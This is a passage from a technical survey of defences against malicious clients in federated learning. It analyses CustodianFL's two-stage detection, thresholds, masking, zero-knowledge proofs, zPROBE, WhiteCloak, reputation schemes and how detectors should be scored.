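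Dou and colleagues tested a modified FLDetector in which the server reassessed clients every round and ignored flagged clients for that round only, instead of removing them and restarting training. Thirty per cent of clients were malicious. Against a single attack, FLDetector often did well, correctly classifying 96% of clients on CIFAR-10 under the Trim attack and 100% under the scaling attack.

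Detection accuracy on CIFAR-10 fell to 69% when some attackers used the scaling attack and others the distributed backdoor. A server that flagged nobody would get 70%, because 70% of the clients were honest. The reported columns for missed attackers and wrongly flagged clients seem to be swapped, since the overall accuracies only add up if they are. This doesn't affect the overall accuracies.

The most serious result came from runs with only honest clients, where FLDetector wrongly flagged 32% to 48% of clients across five datasets and FLAME flagged 35% to 44%. The methods' designs may explain this. FLAME keeps one group that must contain more than half the clients, so with 100 clients it can discard up to 49 honest ones whose updates point in other directions. FLDetector checks whether clients' scores fall into groups, and if the server finds two, it always flags the one with the worse scores.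 Honest clients' scores can also form two groups because some clients are easier to predict than others.

On CIFAR-10, these false alarms were accompanied by lower accuracy, 77% for FLDetector and 72% for FLAME. SafeFL's grouping version reached 84% in the same test, but it flagged almost no clients and so was close to plain averaging. The detection tables that Zhang, Cao and colleagues published in 2022 don't include a run without attackers. In their original design, a single false alarm would permanently remove the clients it flagged.

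## Checking for an attack first and removing clients only then

A server could avoid most of the false alarms that FLDetector and FLAME raised about honest clients by first checking each round for signs of an attack. It would search for malicious clients only if it found such signs, and otherwise average all clients' updates as usual.

Han, Wu and colleagues built a detector that first checks for an attack and removes clients only if it finds one. They argue that attacks on real systems are infrequent, so a method should not interfere in rounds without one. They posted the first version of their paper, *Kick Bad Guys Out!*, in October 2023, named the method RedJasper in a revision two years later, and presented it as CustodianFL at a workshop of the NDSS security conference in February 2026. *FedStrategist* (2025) criticises fixed aggregation rules such as the median and Krum as predictable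 and insensitive to context.

In the ten-client example, the median loses 0.12 of the honest mean in every quiet round. A server that averages unless it detects an attack loses nothing in a quiet round, except when a false alarm makes it remove the dialect writer's 2.4, and then it loses 0.14. If one quiet round in ten sets off a false alarm, the server's average loss over quiet rounds is 0.014, compared with 0.12 for the median.

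### Stage one: is anything unusual?

CustodianFL compares whole models, meaning the last shared model plus the client's update. In each round, the server uses cosine similarity, the measure behind FLTrust's trust scores, to compare a client's model $w_k$ with the last shared model and with the model the same client sent in the previous round. The second comparison should expose a client that suddenly changes its behaviour. If a client has not taken part recently, the server can use the last shared model alone.

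If either similarity falls below 0.5 for even one client, the server goes on to stage two. Otherwise it averages all the models with FedAvg. The first round always goes to stage two, because there are no earlier models to compare with.

The 2023 version of *Kick Bad Guys Out!* measured how often stage one correctly identified whether a round was under attack. Each round had a 40% chance of an attack by one client, which either sent random weights or tried to replace the shared model with a backdoored one. With the threshold at 0.5, stage one classified at least 93% of rounds correctly in every test, and nearly all rounds when the attacker sent random weights.

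That figure combines false alarms and missed attacks. In 100 rounds, about 60 would be quiet and 40 attacked. Seven errors could mean false alarms in 12% of the quiet rounds, missed attacks in 18% of the attacked ones, or some of each. An operator would want to know which, since the main reason to use the method is that it leaves quiet rounds alone.

These attacks are also easy to notice. A cosine similarity of 0.5 corresponds to an angle of 60 degrees, and an update must be at least 87% as long as the model itself to turn the model that far ($\sin 60° = 0.87$). Any shorter update, whatever its direction, keeps the similarity to the last shared model above 0.5. After some training, one round usually changes a model by much less than that, so the small, steady shifts of A Little Is Enough would pass the check.

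In the example, the model has only one parameter, so the cosine is 1 if two models have the same sign and −1 if they don't. If the parameter is 3 and the two attackers send updates of −5, their models become −2, the cosine is −1, and the server goes on to stage two. If the parameter is 10, their models become 5, the cosine is 1, and the server averages all ten updates and gets −0.08, as it would without a detector.

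Cosine similarity also ignores length. An attacker could send the last shared model multiplied by 100, which has a similarity of exactly 1 to that model. If the other nine clients sent models close to the shared one, the average would be about 11 times too long. Stage one would not flag the attacker's model, so it would never reach stage two, which would easily catch it.

To save computation, the server checks only the second-to-last layer of the network. In the small image network that Han and colleagues tested, this layer has 7,936 of the 1,199,882 parameters, or 0.7%. They chose it because its values are larger than those of most other layers, which they take as a sign that it represents the model well. It may do so for clients that train normally, but an attacker that writes its own model can leave this layer alone and change the others.

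### Stage two: which clients to remove

In stage two the server scores every client, including those that looked normal in stage one. The score is the distance between the client's model and the last shared model, which is simply the length of the client's update:

$$L_k = \lVert w_k - w_{\text{old}} \rVert$$

The server computes the mean $\mu$ and standard deviation $\sigma$ of the scores, removes every client whose score is above $\mu + \lambda\sigma$, and averages the remaining models. This is filtering, so a removed client can take part again in the next round.

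Han and colleagues call this the three-sigma rule because 99.7% of values in a normal distribution lie within three standard deviations of the mean. But they chose $\lambda = 0.5$ based on their experiments and used it unless they said otherwise.

The table applies the rule to the example. The scores under attack are 0.8, 0.9, 0.9, 1.0, 1.0, 1.1, 1.1, 2.4, 5 and 5, with a mean of 1.92 and a standard deviation of 1.69. In the quiet round the mean is 1.12 and the standard deviation is 0.46.

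| $\lambda$ | Cut-off under attack | Removed | Result (ideal 1.15) | Cut-off in the quiet round | Removed | Result (ideal 1.12) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 2.76 | Both attackers | 1.15 | 1.35 | Dialect writer | 0.98 |
| 1 | 3.61 | Both attackers | 1.15 | 1.58 | Dialect writer | 0.98 |
| 2 | 5.29 | Nobody | −0.08 | 2.04 | Dialect writer | 0.98 |
| 3 | 6.98 | Nobody | −0.08 | 2.50 | Nobody | 1.12 |

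With $\lambda = 0.5$, the server removes both attackers and no one else when there is an attack. It keeps the dialect writer, whose update the median and FLAME's clipping both suppress. When there is no attack, the same setting removes the dialect writer. With $\lambda = 2$, the server misses both attackers and still removes the dialect writer when there is no attack.

No value of $\lambda$ works in both rounds. In the attack round, the attackers are 1.83 standard deviations above the mean, so the server catches them only if $\lambda$ is below 1.83. In the quiet round, the dialect writer is 2.77 standard deviations above the mean, so the server keeps that client only if $\lambda$ is above 2.77. An operator who sets $\lambda$ at 0.5 therefore depends on stage one to stop the server from going on to stage two in quiet rounds.

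### Why three standard deviations is too many

With $\lambda = 2$, the server would miss the attackers in the example whether they sent −5 or −5,000,000. Their scores raise the mean and standard deviation that define the cut-off, which limits how many standard deviations from the mean they can be.

Suppose $k$ of $n$ clients are attackers who all have the same score, and the honest clients all have another score that is lower by $D$. The mean is then $kD/n$ above the honest score, so the attackers are $D(n-k)/n$ above the mean. The standard deviation, with the usual division by $n - 1$, is

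$$\sigma = D\sqrt{\frac{k(n-k)}{n(n-1)}}$$

Dividing the attackers' distance from the mean by $\sigma$ cancels $D$:

$$\frac{L_k - \mu}{\sigma} = \sqrt{\frac{(n-k)(n-1)}{nk}}$$

Any spread among the honest scores increases $\sigma$ and lowers the ratio. If the attackers' scores differ, at least one lies below this limit. The table gives the limit for ten clients and for a very large number of clients with the same share of attackers.

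| Share of attackers | Limit with 10 clients | Limit with very many clients |
|---|---|---|
| 10% | 2.85 | 3.00 |
| 20% | 1.90 | 2.00 |
| 30% | 1.45 | 1.53 |
| 40% | 1.16 | 1.22 |
| 50% | 0.95 | 1.00 |

With ten clients, a literal three-sigma rule can never remove anyone. Adding clients doesn't help much, because how many standard deviations the attackers' scores can be from the mean depends mainly on the attackers' share of the clients. If 10% or more of the clients are attackers with equal scores, those scores stay within three standard deviations of the mean however many clients there are.

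This explains why 0.5 did best. Han and colleagues chose $\lambda$ in tests where four of ten clients were malicious, so any value above 1.16 would miss at least one attacker in every round. If all four attackers have the same large score, $\lambda = 0.5$ puts the cut-off about two thirds of the way from the honest scores to theirs, which leaves a margin on both sides.

Strictly, the three-sigma criterion differs from the z-score test that CustodianFL uses. Nkurunziza and Vermeire (2014) point out that the criterion leaves the suspect value out when computing the mean and standard deviation, whereas the z-score includes it. Leaving it out removes the limit for a single attacker but doesn't help in the example. With one −5 left out, the other still inflates the standard deviation, and the suspect lies only 2.5 standard deviations from the mean. In the quiet round, the dialect writer would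 lie 13 standard deviations away.

Statisticians call this effect masking. *The problem of masking*, a help page from the statistics software company GraphPad, gives an example in which a test detects a single outlier but detects neither when there are two. Attackers can use masking on purpose, even against $\lambda = 0.5$. If one attacker sends −500 and the other −5, the cut-off rises to 130 and the server removes only the −500. The remaining nine updates average 0.47, the same result this pair achieved against k-means.

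### What a threshold of 0.5 costs honest clients

The paper includes a theorem on false alarms. If the scores follow a normal distribution, the probability that the server removes an honest client is at most

$$\frac{1}{\sqrt{2\pi}\,\lambda}\,e^{-\lambda^2/2}$$

The bound is 0.15% at $\lambda = 3$ but 70% at the value Han and colleagues use. It is loose there, as the exact probability under a normal distribution is 31%. Even so, a server that enters stage two in a round without an attack would remove about three in ten honest clients.

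False alarms are worst when there is no attack or only a quiet one, because loud attackers raise the cut-off well above the honest scores. The score also measures an update's length and ignores its direction. Suppose stage one has triggered stage two and the two attackers send −1 each instead of −5. Their updates now have ordinary lengths, the cut-off is 1.35, and the server removes only the dialect writer. The result is 0.53, while plain averaging of all ten would have given 0.72.

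The assumption that scores are normally distributed is doubtful for non-IID data. Han and colleagues argue that the central limit theorem makes clients' models roughly normal, especially with 30 or more clients. But the theorem applies to sums and averages, and adding clients doesn't change the distribution that each client's score comes from. For example, if one phone in ten belongs to a dialect writer, the scores are as skewed with 3,000 phones as with 30.

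They also set $\lambda$ to 2 for one attack, label flipping, where malicious clients train on wrong labels. A higher $\lambda$ loosens the boundary, so the server removes fewer clients, but they justify the change by saying that the attack is subtle and that 2 gives a tighter boundary. The change may have helped by sparing honest clients, since one label-flipping client in ten does limited damage to an average. But choosing $\lambda$ by the type of attack requires prior knowledge that the method is supposed not to need.

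A more robust cut-off would use the median score and the median distance from it, which a minority of attackers can't inflate much. In the example, the median score under attack is 1.05 and the median distance from it is 0.15. The attackers lie 26 median distances away, while the dialect writer lies 9 away under attack and 14 away in the quiet round. Any cut-off between 14 and 26 would give the right answer in both rounds, but the customary value of about 5 would remove the dialect writer each time. *SD-CSFL* (Alharbi, 2026) avoids assuming a distribution by using conformal prediction to calibrate the cut-off on synthetic data.

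### When attackers know the reference

The last shared model is a poor secret, because the server sends it to every client. An attacker can start from it and craft a harmful model that stays similar to it. Han and colleagues therefore describe a variant in which the server builds its own reference in each round:

1. It clips all the models to a randomly chosen length.
2. It scores them as in Multi-Krum and averages the half with the lowest scores.
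3. It compares each model with this average, and goes on to stage two if any similarity is below the threshold.
4. In stage two it measures each model's distance from the same average and removes clients as before.

This version uses all of the model's parameters, so it closes the gap left by checking a single layer, and it also takes direction into account. Without clipping, in the round where the two attackers send −1, the reference is about 1.0, the attackers are 2.0 from it, and the cut-off is 1.02. The server removes both attackers, but also the dialect writer, who is 1.4 from the reference.

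This way of building the reference creates a new weakness. The server assumes that half the clients may be malicious, so with ten clients it scores each model only by its distance to its three nearest neighbours. If four attackers send identical models, each has three neighbours at a distance of zero and gets a perfect score. The server then builds the reference by averaging the four malicious models and one honest one.

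Suppose two more clients turn malicious, the one that sent 0.8 and one of those that sent 1.1, and all four attackers send −1. The reference is then about −0.6 and the cut-off about 1.68. The server removes the honest clients that sent 1.1 and 2.4, keeps all four attackers, and gets −0.03, whereas the six honest clients average 1.22. Four attackers in ten exceed the limit of Krum's guarantee, which covers at most three.

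Han and colleagues tested the variant with 40% of clients malicious, and accuracy stayed close to its level without an attack. They describe the attack only as adaptive, so it's hard to judge how strong this evidence is. For example, four attackers who each send different random weights would not form the tight group that defeats the reference.

### Proof that the server ran the check

Clients can't see one another's models, so a hospital whose model is repeatedly left out of the average can't tell whether the server followed its stated rule. The server might be dishonest, or an intruder might control it. CustodianFL has the server attach a zero-knowledge proof, a cryptographic proof that it did a calculation correctly, which reveals nothing about the private inputs, including the other clients' models.

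To produce a proof, the server must first rewrite the calculation as a circuit of additions and multiplications on whole numbers. Model parameters are decimals, so the server converts them to fixed-point numbers. Some steps would take many operations in this form, so the circuit only checks their results. For the square root in the standard deviation, the server supplies a whole number $x$, and the circuit checks that $x^2 \le y \le (x+1)^2$. For $y = 20$, the server supplies 4, because 20 lies between 16 and 25.

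Matrix multiplication has a similar shortcut, Freivalds' algorithm. To check that $AB = C$, the circuit multiplies both sides by a random vector $v$ and compares $A(Bv)$ with $Cv$. For matrices with $n$ rows and columns, this reduces the work from the order of $n^3$ multiplications to $n^2$. An incorrect $C$ has only a tiny chance of passing.

The table gives the costs for ten clients on a 16-core cloud machine.

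| Model | Proving stage one | Proving stage two | Checking the proof |
|---|---|---|---|
| Small image network (CNN) | 12 s | 21 s | 3 ms |
| Text network (RNN) | 34 s | 62 s | 3 ms |
| Larger image network (ResNet-56) | 37 s | 63 s | 3 ms |

A proof is 128 bytes long, and the time a client takes to check it doesn't grow with the size of the model, so even a weak phone could check one. The server does nearly all the work, which takes up to 100 seconds in a round that reaches stage two. That is acceptable for a few hospitals that train for hours, but *Kick Bad Guys Out!* lists proving time as a bottleneck for wider use.

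These times cover only the second-to-last layer. The reported circuits grow in proportion to the number of parameters checked, and the full small image network has 151 times as many parameters as that layer. At the same rate, a proof for the whole network would take more than 80 minutes per round. The variant for adaptive attackers needs all the parameters and the distances between every pair of clients, so operators probably can't yet prove it quickly.

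The proof shows only that the server applied the rule, not that the removed clients were malicious. The dialect writer could be wrongly removed and still receive a valid proof. The proof also covers detection but not the averaging that follows. The server can keep its thresholds private, in which case clients know that it used some $\lambda$ but not that it used 0.5. Unless the server commits to its thresholds beforehand, it could change them from one round to the next to suit itself.

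### The experiments

Han and colleagues tested CustodianFL on handwritten characters, two sets of small photographs and lines from Shakespeare, with ten clients by default. They compared it with Multi-Krum, the trimmed mean, the geometric median, bucketing and FoolsGold, which gives less weight to clients whose updates are too similar. In these comparisons, one client in ten was malicious and either sent random weights, set all its weights to zero, flipped labels, or tried to replace the shared model.

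CustodianFL's accuracy stayed closer than that of the other methods to what plain averaging achieves without an attack. On Shakespeare, Multi-Krum stopped improving, perhaps because it always discards half the clients. In further tests with random weights, CustodianFL's accuracy held up when 20% or 40% of clients were malicious, and when the total number of clients was 10, 40, 70 or 100 with 40% malicious. An earlier version of the paper also reports a trial in which 20 real devices, five of them malicious, trained a simple digit classifier for ten rounds.

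Nearly all of these results appear as curves on charts, with few exact figures, so small losses of accuracy are hard to see. A more basic problem is that the backdoor tests report accuracy on ordinary inputs, so a good curve doesn't show that the method stopped the backdoor.

To choose $\lambda$, the paper uses a score of its own:

$$\text{score} = \frac{TP}{TP + FP + M}$$

$TP$ is the number of malicious models removed over the whole run, $FP$ is the number of honest models removed, and $M$ is the total number of malicious models sent. The 2023 version uses $\lambda = 0.5$, so a perfect detector, which removes all $M$ malicious models and no honest ones, scores 0.5. That version reports exactly 0.5 for random weights on all three tasks, and at least 0.37 in every test.

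The score of 0.37 could result from quite different errors. The run had 100 rounds with four attackers and six honest clients in each, so the server received 400 malicious models and 600 honest ones. If it caught every malicious model, it must also have removed about 281 honest ones (47%). If it removed no honest models, it must have missed about 165 malicious ones (41%).

Attackers were present in all of those rounds, so the score doesn't measure performance in rounds without an attack. In a run with no attacks at all, $TP$ and $M$ would both be zero, and the score would be zero whether the server had removed one honest model or a thousand. Han and colleagues therefore chose their threshold using a measure that can't register false alarms in the situation they consider most common.

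The best evidence that CustodianFL keeps clients when there is no attack is a test in which attacks took place in only 10, 40 or 70 of 100 rounds. Accuracy fell very little in each case. With 10 attacked rounds, the server could have removed honest clients in the other 90, so either it seldom did or the removals had little effect on accuracy. The result would be more useful if the paper also gave the number of false alarms and the accuracy of the clients most likely to suffer from them.

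A server can also aim for accuracy in rounds without an attack without running a separate check. The method in *Bayesian Robust Aggregation for Federated Learning* (2025) estimates the mean update while allowing for the probability that each client is honest, and it doesn't need an estimate of the number of attackers. Its reported accuracy is comparable to FedAvg's when nobody attacks. Since it assumes that honest updates follow a normal distribution around their mean, a single update of 2.4 among nine near 1.0 would probably still have little influence on the estimate.

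## Deciding what happens to a flagged client

CustodianFL leaves a flagged client out of one round, while FLDetector expels it and restarts training. Operators can also choose milder or harsher responses, and the choice determines how much damage a false alarm does.

### Five responses, from mild to severe

The mildest response is to keep the client's update but give it less weight. If the server halves the dialect writer's weight in the quiet round, the result is 1.05, compared with the correct 1.12 and the 0.98 it would get by removing the client. Halving is not enough for the two attackers that send −5. It gives 0.47 in a round where the honest mean is 1.15, and even a tenth of the normal weight gives only 1.0. An attacker can also make up for a low weight by sending −50 instead of −5, so the server has to limit the length of updates.

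Leaving out a flagged client for one round completely stops an attacker in that round and does little harm to an honest client flagged by mistake once. But the dialect writer's data stays the same, so the same test will probably flag their phone again in the next round, and the phone can end up permanently excluded without anyone deciding that it should be. Because flags don't carry over between rounds, an attacker can return at full weight in the next round and needs to escape the test only occasionally.

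*PoCQ* (2026), a design for networks without a central server, suspends any participant whose reputation falls too low. The first suspension lasts 5 rounds and later ones last 10, 20 and 40, so an honest participant suspended four times misses 75 rounds. Participants return with their original reputation, so an attacker can do harm again until its score falls. The design also freezes scores in the early rounds, when non-IID updates are so volatile that honest participants could otherwise reach the lowest score before enforcement begins.

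*Trust-Based Incentive Mechanisms in Semi-Decentralized Federated Learning Systems* (2026) adds probation before suspension. In its reference policy, a client with a trust score of at least 0.40 takes part normally. A client scoring between 0.25 and 0.40 takes part in at most every second round, and one scoring below 0.25 sits out two rounds. Clients also pay a deposit when they join and lose part of it after repeated failures, so a false alarm can cost an honest client money.

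Expelling a client does not undo what it has already contributed. *A Taxonomy and Resolution Strategy for Client-Level Disagreements in Federated Learning* (2026) calls expulsion alone a shallow exclusion. A deep exclusion also removes the client's past influence, either by recalculating earlier rounds or by unlearning, which alters the trained model to remove the effect of certain data. FLDetector's restart is a deep exclusion. In its tests, detection began in round 50, so a restart discarded at least 50 rounds of work. If the flag was wrong, the model also permanently loses an honest client's data. An attacker with several clients could force repeated restarts by exposing them one at a time. Any malicious client the server misses takes part in the new run from the beginning.

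The operator can also investigate the client's owner. This can be the most damaging response, because a bank that is accused may lose its place in a consortium, but it is the only one that can establish why the update looked odd. The cause might be a broken scanner, an unusual group of patients or a compromised computer. Even then, an attacker who blames a faulty sensor may be allowed to stay.

### Millions of phones and ten hospitals

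The same response has different effects on a phone keyboard and on a consortium of ten hospitals.

| Response | Phone keyboard | Ten hospitals |
|---|---|---|
| Less weight | One phone makes little difference either way | Keeps some of a hospital's rare data in the model |
| Leave out for one round | The server picks another phone | The round loses a tenth of its clients |
| Suspend | Almost no effect on a phone the server rarely picks | The hospital's data is missing for the whole period |
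| Expel and restart | Losing one phone hardly matters, but restarting is expensive | The model may lose the only data of its kind |
| Investigate | Impractical for most phones | A call to the hospital's data team |

If a server picks 1,000 of 10 million phones in each round, it picks any given phone about once in 10,000 rounds, so a suspension of 40 rounds almost never affects that phone. A permanent ban does, and permanent bans harm the model if the test keeps flagging the same kind of user, such as people who write in a dialect. The server can replace one of these users with another, but not if it bans all of them.

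In *Fairness in Federated Learning*, Taik, Chehbouni and Farnadi (2025) list the harms that a false flag can cause a legitimate client: damage to its reputation, exclusion from future tasks, lost payments and fewer chances to collaborate. They also point out that the owner of a phone both supplies the data and uses the model, whereas a hospital uses the model on its patients. If a consortium expels a hospital or gives it a worse model, the patients bear much of the harm.

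### Reputation over many rounds

A reputation system lets the server start with light penalties and increase them as evidence accumulates. *FedTrident* (2026), a system for vehicles that classify road conditions, raises a vehicle's rating after a good update and lowers it after a bad one, so that an occasional false alarm does not lead to permanent exclusion. *DROP* (2025) uses a penalty score that cannot fall below zero. Without that limit, an attacker could behave well for many rounds and build up credit to offset penalties for a later attack.

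FLARE, which Younesi and colleagues published in November 2025, combines three signals:

- **Consistency.** The server compares the direction of a client's update with a running average of its earlier updates.
- **Anomaly.** The server measures how many standard deviations the update lies from the mean of the round. Up to 2.5 costs the client nothing, and beyond that its score falls exponentially.
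- **Reliability.** The server records how often the client takes part and how steady its response times are.

The attackers in the example could do well on all three. If they send −5 in every round, they are perfectly consistent. Their values inflate the standard deviation, so they are only about 1.9 standard deviations from the mean and get a perfect anomaly score of 1. They may also have fast, steady connections. In the quiet round, the dialect writer is 2.8 standard deviations from the mean and scores 0.87, and a phone with a poor connection also loses reliability points.

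The published formula also sums squared deviations over all parameters. Younesi and colleagues' CIFAR-10 network has 11.2 million parameters, so an ordinary honest update would lie roughly 3,300 from the mean, far beyond the threshold of 2.5. They presumably rescale the distance, but the formula doesn't include that step.

The server combines the signals into a reputation $R$ and compares it with a threshold $\Theta$, which gives the client's weight:

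$$\text{weight} = \begin{cases} 1 & \text{if } R \ge \Theta \\ R/\Theta & \text{if } \Theta/2 \le R < \Theta \\ 0 & \text{if } R < \Theta/2 \end{cases}$$

The threshold starts at 0.5, rises as training settles, and falls when many clients look suspicious. Lowering it spares honest clients when the server has become too strict, but also makes the server more lenient during a large attack.

Clients start with a reputation of 0.5, gain 0.05 for a good round and lose 0.15 for a suspicious one. With the threshold at 0.5, one suspicious round lowers a client's weight to 0.7, and three good rounds restore it. Two suspicious rounds in a row lower its reputation to 0.20, and the server excludes it.

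An attacker can also use these rates to work out how often it can attack. A client that attacks in one round out of four loses 0.15 and regains 0.15 over those four rounds, so it keeps its reputation even if the server catches every attack. Younesi and colleagues tested attackers that misbehaved in 30% of rounds. Such a client loses 0.01 per round on average, so it would take about 25 rounds to fall from 0.5 to the exclusion level.

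Recovery after exclusion is less certain than the description suggests. In the published algorithm, the server treats any client whose reputation is below half the threshold as suspicious and subtracts another 0.15 from that reputation each round. The client can return only if the server picks it again and recalculates its reputation from new signals. Because the server favours clients with high reputations, an honest client could remain excluded.

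Younesi and colleagues tested FLARE with 100 clients, ten per round, for 200 rounds. On CIFAR-10, accuracy was 92.2% when 5% of clients sent random noise and 85.1% when 30% did. Attackers who kept their updates within the normal spread did far more damage. When 20% of clients used one such attack, A Little Is Enough, accuracy was 29.3% on CIFAR-10 and 22.6% on SVHN, a set of photographed house numbers. Guessing would give about 10%.

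The paper gives the same figures for this attack, as 0.293 and 0.226, in a table of how well FLARE detects malicious clients. That table also gives a detection score of 0.855 on CIFAR-10 with no attackers to detect. The numbers probably measure how well the model classifies images, so an operator can't use them to work out how many honest clients FLARE flags.

Reputation scores also change slowly. In the tests of *Byzantine-Robust Federated Learning Framework with Post-Quantum Secure Aggregation* (2026), 20% of clients began reversing their updates in round 10, and the server took 15 to 20 rounds to identify them. Honest clients kept scores above 0.85. Some attackers regained part of their score around rounds 40 to 50 by sending honest updates, but recovery was slow because each new score gave 90% of the weight to the previous one. The same weighting slows the initial response. Even if the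 server gave an attacker zero in every round, the attacker's score would take twelve rounds to fall from 1.0 to below 0.3.

### What secure aggregation hides

The reputation systems above need to see each client's update, which secure aggregation prevents. *zPROBE* (Ghodsi, Javaheripi and colleagues, 2022) describes a common protocol in which every pair of clients agrees on a random mask that one adds and the other subtracts. If the clients with 0.8 and 2.4 agree on 7.3, the server receives 8.1 and −4.9, which reveal nothing useful individually but add up to the correct 3.2. If a client disconnects, its masks no longer cancel, so the others help the server reconstruct and remove them. Each client also adds a mask of its own, which keeps its update private if its message was only delayed and arrives after the server has reconstructed the shared masks. For clients that stay connected, the others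 help the server remove this extra mask instead.

The server can't sort or compare masked numbers, so medians and individual scores need further cryptography. According to *Pushing Forward Multi-Secret-Key Homomorphic Encryption for Private Average Aggregation* (2026), existing protocols are designed mainly for linear functions such as sums.

A simple workaround is to judge the round as a whole. In *Fast, Private, and Protected* (2025), clients test the new model, and if it has become worse, everyone who took part in the round loses reputation. Honest clients regain theirs in later successful rounds. This works only when attackers are rare. If 20% of clients are malicious and the server picks ten at random from a large pool, an honest client shares 87% of its rounds with at least one attacker, compared with 9% if 1% are malicious. Bhaskar and colleagues mention FedGT, which uses group testing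 to identify malicious clients under secure aggregation.

### zPROBE: checking clients against random groups

In zPROBE, the server obtains a reference value from groups of clients and then asks each client to prove that its own update is close enough:

1. The server divides the clients into random groups and uses secure aggregation to learn each group's mean.
2. For each parameter, it takes the median of the group means and sets a limit on the distance from it, based on the standard deviation of those means.
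3. Each client gives a zero-knowledge proof that its update lies within the limit. It has already committed to the update, so it can't change it after learning the limit.
4. The server drops clients that fail and securely adds up the rest.

Suppose the ten clients form pairs with means of −2.1, −1.3, 0.9, 1.0 and 1.1. The median is 0.9 and the standard deviation is 1.5. With a limit of two standard deviations, clients between −2.1 and 3.9 pass, so the server removes both attackers, keeps the dialect writer and gets exactly 1.15. In the quiet round, the pair means are much closer together. If the dialect writer's 2.4 is paired with the 0.8 and the other pairs average 0.9, 0.95, 1.05 and 1.1, the limit is 0.56 and the dialect writer fails.

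The server can also set the limit so that it rejects at least the largest share of attackers it expects. With 50 clients and an expected maximum of 25%, it rejects at least 13 clients even when everyone is honest. It could use the record of who failed to build a reputation score, but a failure under this setting is weak evidence of malice.

Clients don't have to prove anything about most parameters. If an attacker changes 30% of a model's parameters to values outside the limit, 15 random checks detect the attack 99.5% of the time. If the attacker changes only 1%, the same number of checks detects it 14% of the time. Small shifts within the limit pass however many checks the server runs.

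In tests by Ghodsi and colleagues with 25% of clients malicious, zPROBE brought accuracy to within 3 to 7 points of its level without an attack. On clothing images, removing the clients that failed its check and averaging the rest gave 28.6 points more accuracy than using the median of the group means as the update. With 50 clients in seven groups, zPROBE raised a client's computing time on CIFAR-10 to 461 milliseconds, from 231 with ordinary secure aggregation, and each client sent 2.1 megabytes per round.

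Small consortia can't easily use the method. Ghodsi and colleagues found that a known attack could no longer reconstruct recognisable images once groups had more than four clients. Ten hospitals could form only two groups that large, and the median of two values is just their average. The pairs in the example would hide much less from the server.

### WhiteCloak: bans without names

Some systems also hide clients' identities by giving each client a new anonymous credential in every round, so a banned client could return with a new one. *WhiteCloak* (Lu, Cui and Lu, NDSS conference, February 2026) prevents this without revealing the client's identity.

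Each client registers a secret identity once. In every round, it combines that identity with a fresh random number to produce a credential. When the server flags a client, it adds the client's credential and random number to a blacklist. Before joining a later round, every client must prove in zero knowledge that its own identity, combined with the listed random numbers, doesn't produce any of the listed credentials. The blacklisted client can't prove this, even with a new credential, and the server never learns who it is.

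The operator decides how many offences lead to a ban. If faulty software makes an honest phone fail the check in 1% of rounds, banning clients on their second offence would remove 26% of such phones over 100 rounds, while banning them on their fifth would remove 0.3%. Bans expire after a set time if the client commits no further offences. A client can also appeal by resubmitting its original proof, which the server checks again.

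The server bans clients only for breaking fixed rules, such as exceeding the maximum update size or using the wrong encryption key. False alarms are less likely than in zPROBE because an honest client can check its update against the size limit and shrink it before sending, but an attacker that sends 0.7 would also pass. Appeals can correct the server's mistakes but can't help a client whose software broke the rule. Lu and colleagues assume that the server follows the protocol. They outline a shared record that clients could audit but leave its full design for later, so clients don't yet have evidence like CustodianFL's proofs.

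With 500 clients, 25 of them banned, and a model of 19,000 parameters, WhiteCloak added 1.42 seconds and 35.7 kilobytes per client in each round. The paper's introduction lists the extra data as 0.03 kilobytes, but the detailed measurements show it should be about 0.03 megabytes. Most of the overhead comes from ACORN, the protocol that checks the updates. For a text model with 818,000 parameters, those checks took 235 seconds per round, while WhiteCloak added 1.77 seconds.

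### When to remove a client and when to reduce its weight

If only the current round matters, wrongly removing an honest client causes as much error as wrongly keeping a malicious one, which is 0.14 in the quiet round. The server therefore minimizes expected squared error by giving a doubtful client a weight close to the probability that it is honest. If that probability is 70%, a weight of 0.7 gives 1.08, almost exactly the best compromise between 1.12 and 0.98.

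When attackers are rare, most flags fall on honest clients, so a flagged client is often more likely to be honest than the detector's accuracy suggests. If a client has been flagged only once, for its distance from the other clients, the server should therefore usually reduce its weight and limit the length of its update. This matters most when the group is small or the client may hold rare data.

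Removing a client for one round makes sense when its update is so extreme that honest data could hardly explain it, or when the server suspects a backdoor that could survive even if the update gets a low weight. Removal also does little harm when the clients are phones, provided the operator checks that the flagged phones don't all belong to the same kind of user. A longer ban needs repeated evidence, preferably from different tests, since a biased test will flag the same honest client every time. Breaking a rule that the client could have checked beforehand is stronger evidence than sending an unusual update.

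An operator should ask a flagged hospital for an explanation before expelling it, and can reduce the weight of its updates or exclude them while waiting for the answer. Restarting training is worthwhile only if the operator has confirmed the attack and has reason to think its effects remain in the model. If the operator knows when the attack began and has kept a copy of the model from before then, restarting from that copy avoids repeating the earlier rounds.

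## Measuring a detector and measuring an aggregation rule

A detector produces a list of suspected clients, and an aggregation rule produces a model. In an experiment, researchers can check the list because they know which clients they made malicious, and they can check the model on test data. The operator of a live system usually doesn't know which clients are malicious and so can't check the list this way. A detector's published scores therefore help the operator only if the experiment resembled the live system.

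### Scoring a list of suspects

Let $TP$ be the number of malicious clients that the server flags and $FN$ the number it misses. Let $FP$ be the number of honest clients it flags and $TN$ the number it does not flag.

| Measure | Formula | Meaning |
|---|---|---|
| Detection accuracy | $(TP+TN)/(TP+TN+FP+FN)$ | Share of all clients judged correctly |
| False positive rate | $FP/(FP+TN)$ | Share of honest clients flagged |
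| False negative rate | $FN/(FN+TP)$ | Share of malicious clients missed |
| Precision | $TP/(TP+FP)$ | Share of flagged clients that are malicious |

Zhang, Cao and colleagues scored FLDetector with the first three metrics but left out precision, which an operator needs when deciding whether to act on a flag.

Detection accuracy depends on how many attackers the experimenters included. If a share $\alpha$ of the clients are malicious, then

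$$\text{detection accuracy} = 1 - \alpha \cdot \text{FNR} - (1-\alpha)\cdot\text{FPR}$$

where FNR and FPR are the false negative and false positive rates. When $\alpha$ is small, missed attackers hardly affect the result. In a run with no attackers, the false negative rate has no meaning and every flag is wrong, so the false positive rate is the measure to report. CustodianFL's own score is zero in such a run however many honest clients the server removes.

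A fifth measure is the number of rounds from an attacker's first malicious update to the server flagging the attacker. In one test, Zhang, Cao and colleagues had attackers start in round 50, and FLDetector caught them at around round 60. A delay of about ten rounds is expected because FLDetector's suspicion score averages over ten rounds. If the server restarts training after a detection, the delay mostly wastes computing time, but if it keeps the model, the attackers have had about ten rounds to damage it. When the clients are phones, it makes more sense to count only the rounds in which the client took part, because months may pass between them.

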